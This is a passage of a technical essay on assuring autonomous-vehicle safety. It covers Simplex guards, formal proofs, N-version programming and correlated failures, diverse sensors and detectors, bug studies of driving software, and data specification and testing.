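Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having the learned software send lane positions to the guard. The guard also alerts the learned planner to obstacles it has missed, so that the planner can try to find a way around them before the guard stops the car.

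Safety standards normally forbid a guard to rely on anything that can't be verified. The main theorem gives a condition under which such reliance is acceptable. Two functions are independent if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. If the guard uses learned outputs only from functions that are independent of the obstacle detector, a fault in the obstacle detector alone still cannot make the car fail. Perception Simplex gave the same guarantee. The guard must not use the output of a step that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that step could then disable both.

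The car carries out the planner's proposal if it passes the guard's check. If only a revised proposal passes, the car carries out that one, and if neither passes, it uses the guard's own braking. A second theorem shows that the chosen action is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action and the car starts in a recoverable set. The other assumptions are that the sensors work, every obstacle is stationary and the lane detection is correct.

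Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes. They argue that a car without working brakes or correct lane positions is dangerous whatever its guard does. The comparison is only partly convincing, because brakes are conventional parts with a long record and the lane detector is learned. If the lane detector places an obstacle in the wrong lane and the obstacle detector misses that obstacle, the guard will only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when both detectors fail, the car is at least as likely to crash as under Perception Simplex, though no more likely than without a guard.

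Such double failures may also be more common than the word "independent" suggests, because it describes only how the functions are connected. In the experiments, a single end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could conceivably corrupt both outputs at once.

Those experiments used a driving simulator, with no other traffic and in clear daylight. The researchers made the learned driver behave as if an obstacle were not there, and ran each case ten times:

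| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information made the guard more permissive, but the guard still stopped the car needlessly in three of ten runs. Neither guarded version finished the route when an obstacle was in the car's own lane. The end-to-end network could not accept the guard's constraints, so the researchers tested communication from the guard to the planner in a different simulator with a different planner. The car finished 29 of 39 runs in that test, but these changes make the result hard to compare with the earlier ones. The researchers have not yet tested communication in both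 directions together.

### What a formal proof covers

A "formally verified" guard has been proved correct with respect to a mathematical model. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the RSS distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. They proved that cars obeying the rule never collide lengthwise, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that any distance shorter than the rule requires would allow a collision, and they translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof.

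| Guard | What the researchers proved | What lies outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| RSS distance rule | Cars that keep to the limits never collide lengthwise | Tyre friction, sideways movement and rounding errors in the code |
| Lidar detector | The step that separates obstacles from the ground finds everything in the detection region | Later steps that group points and filter out noise; sensor failures |
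| Synergistic Simplex | Missing an obstacle cannot by itself cause a failure | Moving obstacles, sensor failures and wrong lane positions |

None of these proofs shows that a particular street fits the model. Strauss and Mitsch partly address this by deriving monitors from the proof. These monitors compare each movement of the cars with what the model allows. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm early enough for the proper response to prevent the collision. The monitor is less useful when the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, because the gap may already be too short by the time the monitor can detect this.

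*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* finds that variable conditions make it hard for RSS to be both safe and permissive. If ice limits the rear car to braking at 1 m/s² while the front car has reached dry road, the minimum gap in the earlier example grows from 40 to 206 metres. A car that always allowed for ice could hardly use a busy road. It can instead set its limits to suit the current conditions, but it may set them wrongly, and the proof does not cover how often that will happen.

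### False alarms and simple rules

A guard runs so many checks that even a tiny rate of false alarms becomes a nuisance. If it checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check in a million, it will stop the car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 10,000 cars on the road, that is 360 needless stops an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove most of the random ones, but it takes another 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 17.7 m/s travels 3.5 metres. Waiting also would not help with a harmless object that triggers every check.

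Nuclear power stations deal with a similar problem by putting a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. The limitation system keeps the plant running within safe limits, so the shutdown system rarely has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby propose intermediate guards that would do the same for cars. For example, an intermediate guard would change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, before the emergency guard had to brake hard for it. The driving software also has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the guard.

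Simple rules can be wrong even when the guard applies them perfectly. Bansal, Kim and colleagues discuss a deer that jumps in front of the car. Their guard brakes if the learned software has missed the deer, but stops intervening as soon as the software detects it, even if the car then hits the animal. Their reason is that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the guard cannot determine which is worse.

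Other hazards fall outside a guard's rules. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not against side collisions at junctions. They also mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. A rule about following distance would not have prevented these incidents, and a guard that stops the car could make them worse.

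### Checking predictions against the sensors

A guard for city streets will probably need some learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby propose a way to check it. Most perception systems work from effects to causes, turning images or lidar points into a list of objects. Bloomfield and Rushby would reverse this, as human perception is believed to do. They would build perception around the kind of self-check Steiner describes. The car would use its model of its surroundings to predict sensor readings, compare them with the real ones, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The size of the error would continuously indicate how accurate the model is.

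A large error, or "surprise", starts a slower process that looks for an explanation. For example, a vehicle that the car has been following for some time may suddenly disappear. The slower process may infer that an undetected object, such as a white lorry against a cloudy sky, has come between them. It then adds a lorry to the model, which makes the perception system look for one in the next readings. Meanwhile, the car can change lanes as a precaution.

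This could help at the crossing once the wheelchair user starts to move. While they wait on the kerb, the label "street furniture" predicts the readings as well as "person" does, so there is no surprise. But if they cross at one metre per second, they travel ten centimetres between readings taken a tenth of a second apart, and the prediction that furniture stays still soon fails.

The method cannot reveal an object that leaves no trace in any sensor, because a model without that object still predicts the readings perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore claim only modest confidence for this kind of perception, enough to argue that the conventional backup will rarely have to act. They would increase that confidence by feeding several differently built perception systems into the same model, but they see no feasible way to show that such systems fail independently, because some scenes are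 hard for all of them.

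## Use diverse versions and measure whether they fail together

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether programs developed separately fail independently. The debate began with conventional code, but its main lesson, that some inputs are hard for every version to handle, applies equally to planners and pedestrian detectors.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the outputs, as in triple modular redundancy. Designers hope that separate teams will make different mistakes. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

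Some supporters wanted to use this gain to save money on testing. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, cite a suggestion that developers could buy their versions by mail order from hobbyists. By then, Swedish State Railways was already using multi-version programming around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed.

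These plans relied on independent failures, which earlier experiments had either assumed or not been designed to test.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

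Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. The test of independence worked like this:

1. From the versions' individual failure rates, calculate the probability P that two or more fail on the same case if they fail independently.
2. Multiply P by the million cases, which gives about 127 expected coincidences.
3. Count the actual coincidences. There were 1,255.
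4. Divide the excess by the standard deviation, √(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of cases.

The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. On two of the test cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. One of the affected programs failed 231 times, and another failed on 37 of those same cases. Knight and Leveson found nothing wrong with the specification, and the common faults they first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

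Diversity still helped a great deal on average:

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One version | 700 |
| Three versions with a vote | 40 |
| Three versions with a vote, if they failed independently | about 1 |

An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the benefit nearly fortyfold. An average also gives little assurance to someone who has to approve one particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

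### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis, who had promoted N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and from his former students. They objected that the programmers were students following a casual process, that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, and that 200 tests were too few. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

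In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that they followed the method described in Avižienis's own papers, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests were in addition to the programmers' own testing. UCLA's latest specification was longer, at 64 pages, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less freedom to differ. The critics also counted identical faults in that experiment without testing whether the versions failed on the same inputs. Such a count can miss shared failures, because quite different faults sometimes cause failures on the same input.

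The best evidence in the reply is a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method close to UCLA's and in which one of the critics took part. Its results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. The objection to using students is fair, but it applies to the UCLA experiments as well, and it is not obvious that professionals would make more varied mistakes. In the original experiment, the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other participants' programs.

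Another objection matters more for vehicles. One critic argued that a majority of versions failing in different ways should not count as a failure, because a vote produces a wrong output only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no output when it needs to has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system can respond safely when its versions disagree. A car in a tunnel has no response as safe as a railway signal turning red.

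### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why separate teams are not enough. They consider all the programs that programmers might write to a specification, and define the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

If two teams work independently, then for any given input x both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall probability is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

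P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure probability of one version. Its square is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is never negative.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that 10% of versions fail on each hard input, and that no version fails on any other input. One version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Almost all of it is the variance, across inputs, of the probability that a version fails. If the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

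Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true in practice. Engineers cannot use their formula to predict how reliable a particular pair will be, because it averages over pairs that nobody has built, and estimating the difficulty of each input, θ, would take many versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume independence.

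The cost of extra versions used to be another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. The formula applies to these programs too. Ten versions from one model could easily share more blind spots than ten from separate teams, because they all come from the same training.

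### Making the versions differ on purpose

A project manager can also force the teams to differ, for example by giving them different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

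The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs, but it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. The pair is then more reliable than independence would predict. In the example above, suppose methods A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs, though not necessarily the same ones:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
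|---|---|---|
| All | 10⁻⁴ | 100 times as high |
| Half | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 times as high |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | The same |
| None | 0 | Better |

Even methods that share only half their hard inputs are far from independent, and developers rarely know beforehand which inputs a method will make hard. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and negative in another data set, though they call the negative case rather contrived. If method B is very different from method A but worse, a pair of versions built with A and B may fail more often than a pair built with A alone.

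Airbus and Boeing made opposite decisions about diverse software. The Airbus A320 controls its pitch with four different programs, running on two types of computer from different manufacturers. Its certification did not rely on this diversity, which was only an additional reason for confidence. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the development teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version.

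### A robot with two planning models

Researchers at LAAS applied diversity to a robot's planner. The planner relies on a model of the possible actions and their constraints, and a mistake in the model can produce a bad plan or none at all. Powell, Arlat and colleagues (2011), in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, ruled out voting because two correct plans can look very different, like the two ways round the boulder. They gave the robot two models and a simple coordinator that switches between them when it detects a problem. One model gives positions as coordinates, and the other uses a fixed set of named places.

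The coordinator requests a new plan from the other model if the planner takes too long, an action in the plan fails, or the robot has not reached a goal it should have reached. If every model fails in turn from the same starting state, the coordinator reports that the mission has failed, so that an operator can put the robot into a safe state.

The researchers tested this on a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, communicate with an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. They introduced 28 faults into the first model, one at a time, and ran 48 missions with each. By the strictest measure, which counts a mission as failed if the rover misses any goal, the second model improved results by 41% in the three easier environments and by 29% when they included the hardest. But the rover still did worse than one with a single, fault-free model, because the coordinator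 detected a bad plan only after part of it had failed, when some goals could no longer be achieved. A program that checked plans before the rover carried them out might have prevented this, but the researchers had not built one.

These results show that switching models helps when the second model is sound. The researchers put all the faults into the first model, so the results do not show how often two models would be wrong together. To measure that, the researchers would have to have a separate team write each model and then look for missions on which both fail.

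### Several detectors

The Eckhardt–Lee model also applies to learned detectors if we treat training as the equivalent of programming. Each training run then produces one of many possible detectors, and θ(x) is the proportion of them that would miss the person in scene x. Training the same network again from different random starting weights can produce a detector that misses people in the same scenes, because both learned from the same data.

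If the training images include no wheelchairs, every detector trained on them may miss wheelchair users. Suppose that one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and that every detector misses all wheelchair users and nobody else. Each detector then misses 0.2% of pedestrians. If their failures were independent, two detectors would both miss four pedestrians in a million on average. Instead, they both miss the same 0.2%, which is 500 times as many. Adding more detectors trained on the same images would not lower this rate.

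A developer can measure how often two detectors fail together by running them on the same labelled recordings and counting the people both miss. In a hypothetical example, each detector misses 1,000 of 100,000 people. If their failures were independent, both would miss about ten of the same people. If both miss 300, the second detector catches 70% of the people the first one misses, so adding it makes misses about three times rarer, rather than the hundred times expected from independent failures.

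If the recordings come from the same drives as the training images, they contain no wheelchairs either, and the overlap will look misleadingly small. The overlap, like the failure rate, also depends on how often each kind of scene occurs. Counting separately for each kind of road user and weather would make this easier to see, although the rarest combinations may have too few joint misses for a useful count.

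A car that brakes whenever either detector reports a person will also brake for nearly all the false alarms of both. Braking only when both detectors report a person would avoid many of these false alarms, but the car would then fail to brake for anyone whom either detector missed.

Running one program on slightly different inputs is another form of diversity, and it costs less than developing several versions. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made the Knight–Leveson programs fail, then ran the programs again. The probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A moving car gets slightly different inputs automatically with each new camera frame, but this does little for people whom the detector misses in every frame.

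### Different sensors

Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, so they offer a stronger form of forced diversity than two networks that share a camera. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood explains joint failures of components the same way as joint failures of programs. If the probability of failure varies with the operating environment, similar components will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, while deliberately different ones might do better.

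Fog can undermine this diversity because it impairs both the camera and the lidar. For example, low sun might impair the camera during 0.5% of driving, heavy spray might impair the lidar during another 0.5%, and fog might impair both during a further 0.5%. Suppose each system misses one person in ten in the conditions that impair it, and nobody otherwise. This is the "half" row of the table above, so the two systems miss the same person 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and always in fog. Adding radar would help because it works much better in fog.

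Adding a third sensor does not fill a gap in the training data that all the detectors share. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that, in conventional systems, different sensors are a good defence against shared physical failures but give no assurance that the software processing their signals will fail independently. A developer who wants to claim little overlap in failures needs evidence about the sensors and separate evidence about the training data.

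### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which an assessor can multiply two probabilities without measuring the overlap. Channel A is a complex system that certainly has some faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it has no design fault that could ever make it fail in use. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Then, for each demand (an occasion on which the system has to act),

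P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once both probabilities are known, because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. When A fails, the assessor learns that the demand was probably hard, but nothing about whether B contains a fault.

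If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. The two figures can be multiplied because the doubt about whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. If B is instead known to fail on 1% of demands, those could include every demand on which A fails, so without evidence about overlap the assessor can claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands.

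The difficult part is justifying that first figure. Testing alone is not enough, because a channel that has passed every test may still fail on the next input. A mathematical proof is much stronger evidence, but it may contain a mistake or start from the wrong requirements. An assessor could look at the record of similar channels, but would need about 300 with no design failures throughout their service to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are imperfect. Few kinds of component have such a record, so in practice assessors have to rely largely on expert judgement.

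The assessor is also unsure about both probabilities, and the doubts may be connected. For example, there might be a 90% chance that the engineers understood the problem well, in which case A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they misunderstood it, A fails on one in 100 and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the average probabilities for A and B gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, but averaging the products from the two cases gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times as much. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* addresses this uncertainty. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failures are so rare that they hardly matter in practice.

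The result suits the drone that has to stay inside its block of airspace, because a conventional guard for that one property could plausibly be free of design faults. Hardware failures would still need a separate calculation. For a car, the result's usefulness depends largely on how demanding the property is. A geometric lidar guard might be perfect at finding stationary obstacles above a certain height in clear weather. But it is certainly imperfect at ensuring that the car always gives way to pedestrians, as the case of the mislabelled wheelchair user shows. For that property, the probability of imperfection is 1, so the formula gives no better bound than A's own failure rate.

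## Specify and build the software and its training data

Littlewood and Rushby's formula helps only with a channel that might contain no design faults, and most of a car's software will contain some. Developers therefore need to know which faults to expect. Companies rarely publish the bugs in their driving software, so researchers have studied open-source projects, whose bug reports and fixes are public.

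### Where developers have found faults

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, classified 499 bugs in two driving systems: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, which an industry foundation runs. Each column below is a separate ranking:

| Main causes | Main symptoms | Core components with most bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly implemented algorithm, 28% | Software does not build or install, 16% | Planning, 27% |
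| Wrong configuration, 27% | Logic error, 11% | Perception, 17% |
| Wrong documentation, 10% | Crash of the program, 11% | Localisation, 11% |

Of these bugs, 140 affected driving, for example by making the car hold the wrong speed or leave its lane. Of those, 90 were in planning. The bug reports explicitly described only five bugs as safety or security problems, but Garcia and colleagues think that many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical too.

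In California's disengagement reports, perception caused about twice as many problems as planning and control. These reports probably count different things from a study of code changes. Developers usually fix a detector by retraining it, so such a study will miss most functional insufficiencies.

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the record to November 2023 with 1,331 fixes. Changes to path planning made up 22.9% of the fixes, and corrections to how data passes through the program made up 13.6%. The study included only fixes that changed a single file, which leaves out many faults that involve several components. Results differ greatly between projects. Planning accounted for 38% of Apollo's bugs and 16% of Autoware's in the 2020 study, but path planning accounted for 9% of Apollo's fixes and 27% of Autoware's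 in the 2025 study. The categories are not identical, but the reversal suggests that the percentages partly reflect what each team was working on. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in a third system, the driver-assistance program OpenPilot, where the largest group, at 31%, concerned the interface with particular models of car.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a toolkit in which separate programs exchange messages. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) examined 221 bugs in seven ROS-based systems. Ordinary programming mistakes contributed to 123 of them, and problems with building or deploying the software contributed to 77. Some bugs had both causes. In one case, a wrong parameter name made a robot report its position (x, y, z) as (x, x, x). ROS programs find each other's messages by plain-text names,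 so a misspelt name often causes no error until the robot runs. If a program asks for a setting that does not exist, ROS may use a default value without warning.

Faults between components can be more dangerous. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 121 such faults from ten projects and found that 19% came from connecting the programs wrongly. It also describes a robot whose control module crashed when a user cancelled a task, leaving the robot moving even after it had hit an obstacle.

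Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) collected 569 bugs from the open-source drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot for *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. They judged 168 to be specific to drones and traced them to eight causes, including wrong limits, misused formulas and poor support for particular hardware. In one case, the developers had forgotten to limit a calculated velocity, and the drone flew away.

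All of these studies count faults that somebody noticed and usually fixed. None measures how often the faults made a vehicle fail. Even reproducing the faults takes a lot of work. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) reports six person-months of manual effort to build a database of 885 faults.

### What "detect pedestrians" leaves out

The robot that reported (x, x, x) was plainly wrong, because a developer can write down what it should have reported. No such description covers every correct output of a learned detector. The National Academies committee says that the training data specify a learned component. Those data give the right answer only for the images they contain.

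The written requirement "detect pedestrians" does not settle this either. If the detector misses a person who is 90 metres away and mostly behind a van, nobody can say whether it has failed. Before a test can have a result, the developer has to state something like this, in which all the figures are invented:

| What to state | Example for a city car |
|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone on foot, in a wheelchair, on a mobility scooter, pushing a bicycle or lying in the road |
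| Range | Up to 80 metres ahead |
| Occlusion | Anyone at least half visible |
| Output | A "person" label and a position accurate to half a metre, within half a second |
| Permitted misses | At most one person in 10,000, for each group separately |
| Permitted false alarms | At most one in 100 hours of driving |
| Conditions | Day and night, rain and low sun, but no snow |
| Data | Every group in every condition, with two people checking each label |

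The required detection range depends on the car's speed and how hard it can brake. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² on a wet road travels 63 metres while stopping. Half a second for detection and a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond add 15 metres, for a total of 78. On a dry road, with braking at 6 m/s² and the same delays, 46 metres would be enough.

The occlusion limit divides the work between the detection and planning teams. If the detector does not have to find people who are less than half visible, the planner has to make the vehicle pass a parked van slowly enough to stop for someone stepping out from behind it. If nobody writes the limit down, each team may assume that the other is handling these cases.

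The permitted error determines how much test data the developer needs. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one person in 10,000, the developer must test it on about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Since the limit applies to each group separately, the test data must include about 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users. The labels must also be more accurate than the detector. If one label in 1,000 marks a person where there is none, a perfect detector will appear to miss ten times as many people as the requirement permits. Bansal and colleagues attributed most of their lidar guard's apparent misses to inaccurate labels.

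The National Academies committee recommends combining an analysis of how the collected data vary with an analysis of the domain in which the system will operate. If the training images include no wheelchair users, only the domain analysis could reveal the gap, because a statistical study of the images cannot identify a group that never appears in them. According to the committee, machine-learning researchers usually assume that somebody has already collected the data, and engineers still lack good tools for specifying what to collect.

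### The data lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published its specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It supplements the standards on malfunctions (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448). Developers first derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle. They then treat each dataset as an engineered product with a lifecycle of its own. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean:

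1. Requirements: state which people, places and conditions the data must cover, and how accurate the labels must be.
2. Design: choose the cities, cameras and labelling rules, and decide how to separate the training data from the test data.
3. Implementation: record, select and label the images.
4. Verification: check the data against the requirements, for example by counting the wheelchair users recorded at night.
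5. Validation: check that data meeting those requirements are suitable for the detector's real task.
6. Maintenance: revise the data when the city, the cameras or the operational design domain changes.

Alongside these steps, engineers analyse how a flaw in the data could lead to harm. For example, if the same person appears in both the training and the test images, the test result will be better than the model's real performance. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers choosing and training the model, testing the trained component against its safety requirements, establishing confidence in the training software, and monitoring after release.

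The specification covers everything from parking aids to robotaxis, so it reasonably sets no general error limit or minimum number of images. Developers have to choose their own figures and defend them. But a team that never thinks of wheelchair users could complete all six steps and still produce the faulty detector. The validation step offers the best chance of catching the omission, particularly if it is done by people who did not write the requirements.

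### Checks on code and mission logic

No single check catches all these faults. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* for combining formal and empirical methods, some applied before a system runs and others while it runs.

The simplest check is traceability. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, then follow the links in both directions to find missing functions and functions that nobody asked for. Traceability does not show whether a requirement is wrong. It also works only partly for a learned component, because engineers can link "detect wheelchair users" to images and test results but not to particular weights in the network.

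Code analysis tools look for faults such as uninitialised variables without running the program. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that monthly scans of ArduPilot found 889 defects over four years. Simple tools can also find missing or incompatible software packages. *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020) estimates that these problems cause up to 15% of reported ROS bugs.

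These tools miss faults whose cause lies outside the code. In one PX4 bug that Wang and colleagues describe, the software converted a sensor's pressure reading before its temperature reading. This order was wrong because the pressure conversion used a result from the temperature conversion. That dependency was inside the sensor's driver, and the two lines of code shared no variables that would have shown it. A developer found the mistake while working from the sensor's data sheet.

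Model checking suits the logic that selects a vehicle's next action. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and checks whether any breaks a stated rule. For example, a delivery drone might have five mission stages: take-off, cruise, descent, release and return. Its battery is either adequate or low, its radio link up or lost, its package attached or gone, and its height safe or unsafe for a release. That gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 states. The rule is that the drone never releases the package at an unsafe height.

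The checker starts with the drone on the ground and tries every possible event in every state it reaches. It might find that the drone breaks the rule if the radio link fails during the descent, the drone climbs to regain the signal, and the mission then resumes at "release". A human tester could easily overlook this sequence. The checker reports it step by step, so an engineer can see what to change.

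Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. Planners also work with continuous positions and speeds, which engineers must group into a manageable number of ranges. The model-checking result then applies to this simplified model, which may differ from the real code. *Avis* (2021) narrows this gap by applying model checking to the drone's actual flight software.

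*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) searches PX4 and ArduPilot for flaws in mission logic by analysing the code for suspicious commands and then running them to rule out false alarms. In PX4, for example, a mission can include a command that forces the drone to disarm, which switches off its motors. This kind of search cannot show that no flaws remain, whereas a model checker that has explored a complete model can do so for that model.

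None of these methods yet extends to a modern detector. The National Academies committee reports that methods for verifying neural networks are tested on collections of tiny images and are orders of magnitude behind current perception models.

### Simulation with an automatic judge

A simulator can run thousands of scenarios overnight, but testers need a way to decide whether the vehicle behaved correctly in each one. Wang and colleagues point out that this is hard for drones. A drone told to fly from A to B may take different paths on different days, and all of them may be acceptable. Even an identical path could be wrong if the wind has changed. Wang and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on experts to judge the results, and that judgement may be unreliable.

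Road vehicles are easier to judge because traffic law supplies some of the rules. The tool in *DriveFuzz* (2022) repeatedly alters a simulated scenario, for example by moving a pedestrian or changing the weather, and keeps the changes that make the driving worse. It then checks automatically for dangerous behaviour, using criteria based on traffic rules. *DriveFuzz* reports 30 new bugs in Autoware and a second driving program, and three in the simulator.

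The rules for judging whether a car has driven safely need as much care as any other requirement. "The car must not enter a crossing while someone is on it" would fail a car that waits for a pedestrian to pass and then drives safely behind them. "The car must not collide" would fail a car that another driver hits from behind. A more lenient rule may pass a car that frightens a pedestrian into jumping back.

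A failure in simulation can come from the simulator rather than the driving software. In one DriveFuzz run, Autoware drifted off its path, steered further and further left to correct itself, and still drove into a building. Its commands were reasonable, but the simulator, CARLA, was not applying them properly to the simulated car. An engineer who trusted the simulator might have changed Autoware's steering and made a real car drive worse.

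A simulator can also hide a fault. If it gives a drone's software pressure readings that are already converted, the faulty conversion in PX4 never runs. If its library of pedestrians has no wheelchair users, simulated crossings won't show whether the detector recognises them. Wang and colleagues note that drone simulators are often too simple to reproduce the small disturbances that trigger some bugs. Engineers can guard against these hidden faults by repeating a sample of simulated runs on a real vehicle, including runs the software passed.

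### Does a rigorous process give a reliable product?

Integrity levels rest on the assumption that a rigorous process yields a reliable product, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to data. A direct test would compare the in-service failure rates of many products at each level. This is hard because companies rarely publish those rates and the best products have few failures to count. Products at the strictest levels also tend to have experienced teams, simple designs and redundant hardware, so a low failure rate would not show how much the process contributed.

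The indirect evidence supports the weaker claim that particular checks remove particular faults. Timperley and colleagues conclude that developers could have caught some of the ROS bugs with existing practices, such as type checking and automatic testing after every change. Of 156 fixed bugs that had caused failures when the software started or ran, only 15 had fixes that included a new or changed test that could stop the same fault from returning.

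Having fewer faults does not guarantee proportionately fewer failures. Suppose a program has ten faults, of which nine each cause one failure per million hours and the tenth causes one per 1,000 hours. Removing the nine would eliminate 90% of the faults but less than 1% of the failures.

Programs built by the same process can also vary widely in reliability, as the Knight–Leveson programs did, although a stricter process might have narrowed the range. An assessor who knows only the team's process therefore knows something about its typical product but much less about the one going into the car. The process is a good reason to expect fewer faults, but it does not justify a figure such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

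### Understandable systems and AI-written code

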